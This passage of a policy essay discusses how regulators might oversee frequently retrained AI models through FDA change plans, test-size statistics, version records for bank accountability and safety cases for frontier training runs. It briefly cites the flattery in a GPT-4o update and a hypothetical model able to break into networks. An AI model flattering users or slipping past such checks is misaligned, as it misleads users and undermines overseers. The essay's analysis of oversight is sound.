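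I think the objection is strong against approving each version but much weaker against the regimes described here, because they all allow routine retraining to continue. It still matters for unplanned changes. If a hospital finds that the heart software performs badly on a new type of probe that the plan doesn't mention, the manufacturer may have to wait for the FDA before releasing a significant correction. In the meantime, the manufacturer could warn hospitals not to use the software with that probe.

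### Approving changes nobody has seen

Approving a plan in advance has the opposite weakness. The FDA reviews the plan for the heart software before the future versions exist, so it can't judge how they will behave, only whether the protocol would stop a bad one.

Suppose the protocol requires 90% of 400 test scans to be usable, and a new version's true rate is 88%. That version would pass about one time in eight by chance. If the manufacturer retrains every month, and each version is equally poor and is tested on a fresh set of scans, the chance that at least one of the year's 12 versions passes is about 80%. With 1,600 scans per test, that chance falls to about 8%. A reviewer should therefore check the size of the test and the number of attempts the plan allows, as well as the pass mark.

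A larger test won't find a problem that it doesn't measure, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update. The FDA's insistence on a few specific changes helps because it's easier to anticipate what could go wrong when a manufacturer adds two types of probe than when it changes several rewards and data sources at once.

A plan could also limit how much the model may differ from the version the regulator reviewed. For example, the heart software might have to agree with that version on at least 95% of scans, with a person examining the rest. The limit would block some improvements, since a better model has to disagree with a worse one on some scans. But it would stop a long series of permitted changes from producing a very different device without anyone reviewing it.

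### Accountability afterwards

Some financial regulators doubt that keeping a person in the loop is the right safeguard. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

Making a manager responsible for a bad model seems more useful than having a junior employee approve 200 versions a day, because the manager then has a reason to pay for good tests and listen to the people who run them. But the manager can only be held to account if somebody notices the harm and can trace it. A customer whose bank refuses a card payment finds out at once, whereas a loan applicant may never learn that last month's version would have accepted her.

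Tracing harm to a particular version of a model requires good records. If a bank retrains its model nightly and a customer complains in June about a decision made in January, the bank has to find which of about 150 versions made it, along with the data and tests behind that version. If the bank has deleted those records, it can still name the responsible manager, but it can't establish what the manager should have done differently.

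### Safety cases before training continues

These rules mainly concern systems in use or on sale. Some researchers want developers of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, to justify training them as well.

One proposal is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but the debate about how to apply them to frontier AI is still at an early stage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and its definition of "development" explicitly includes training and fine-tuning.

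Before a training run continues, for example, a developer might have to argue that the next stage won't produce a model able to break into computer networks, or that the developer's own security would contain such a model. The evidence could include tests of the current version, results from smaller models and limits on the tools the model can use during training. A checklist would record that the developer ran each test, but in a safety case the developer also has to explain why passing them means the next stage is safe. A reviewer can then dispute that reasoning.

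Like the FDA's plans, the argument is about a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer could reduce the uncertainty by training in stages and pausing after each one to test the model and revise the argument. With shorter stages, the developer doesn't have to predict as far ahead, but training costs more because expensive machines may sit idle during each pause.

Someone also has to decide whether the safety case is good enough. If the developer decides, the arrangement has the same weakness as self-assessment under the EU AI Act. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let qualitative concerns block a release, but that decision also stays with the company. The promise applies only at launch, after training has finished.

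For a model that learns from live users, such as Cursor's Composer, training and release are hard to separate. Requiring a safety case for each version would mean writing four or five a day. One safety case for the whole loop would be more practical. It would have to specify what the reward measures, how far the model may change and what result would pause the loop for human review.
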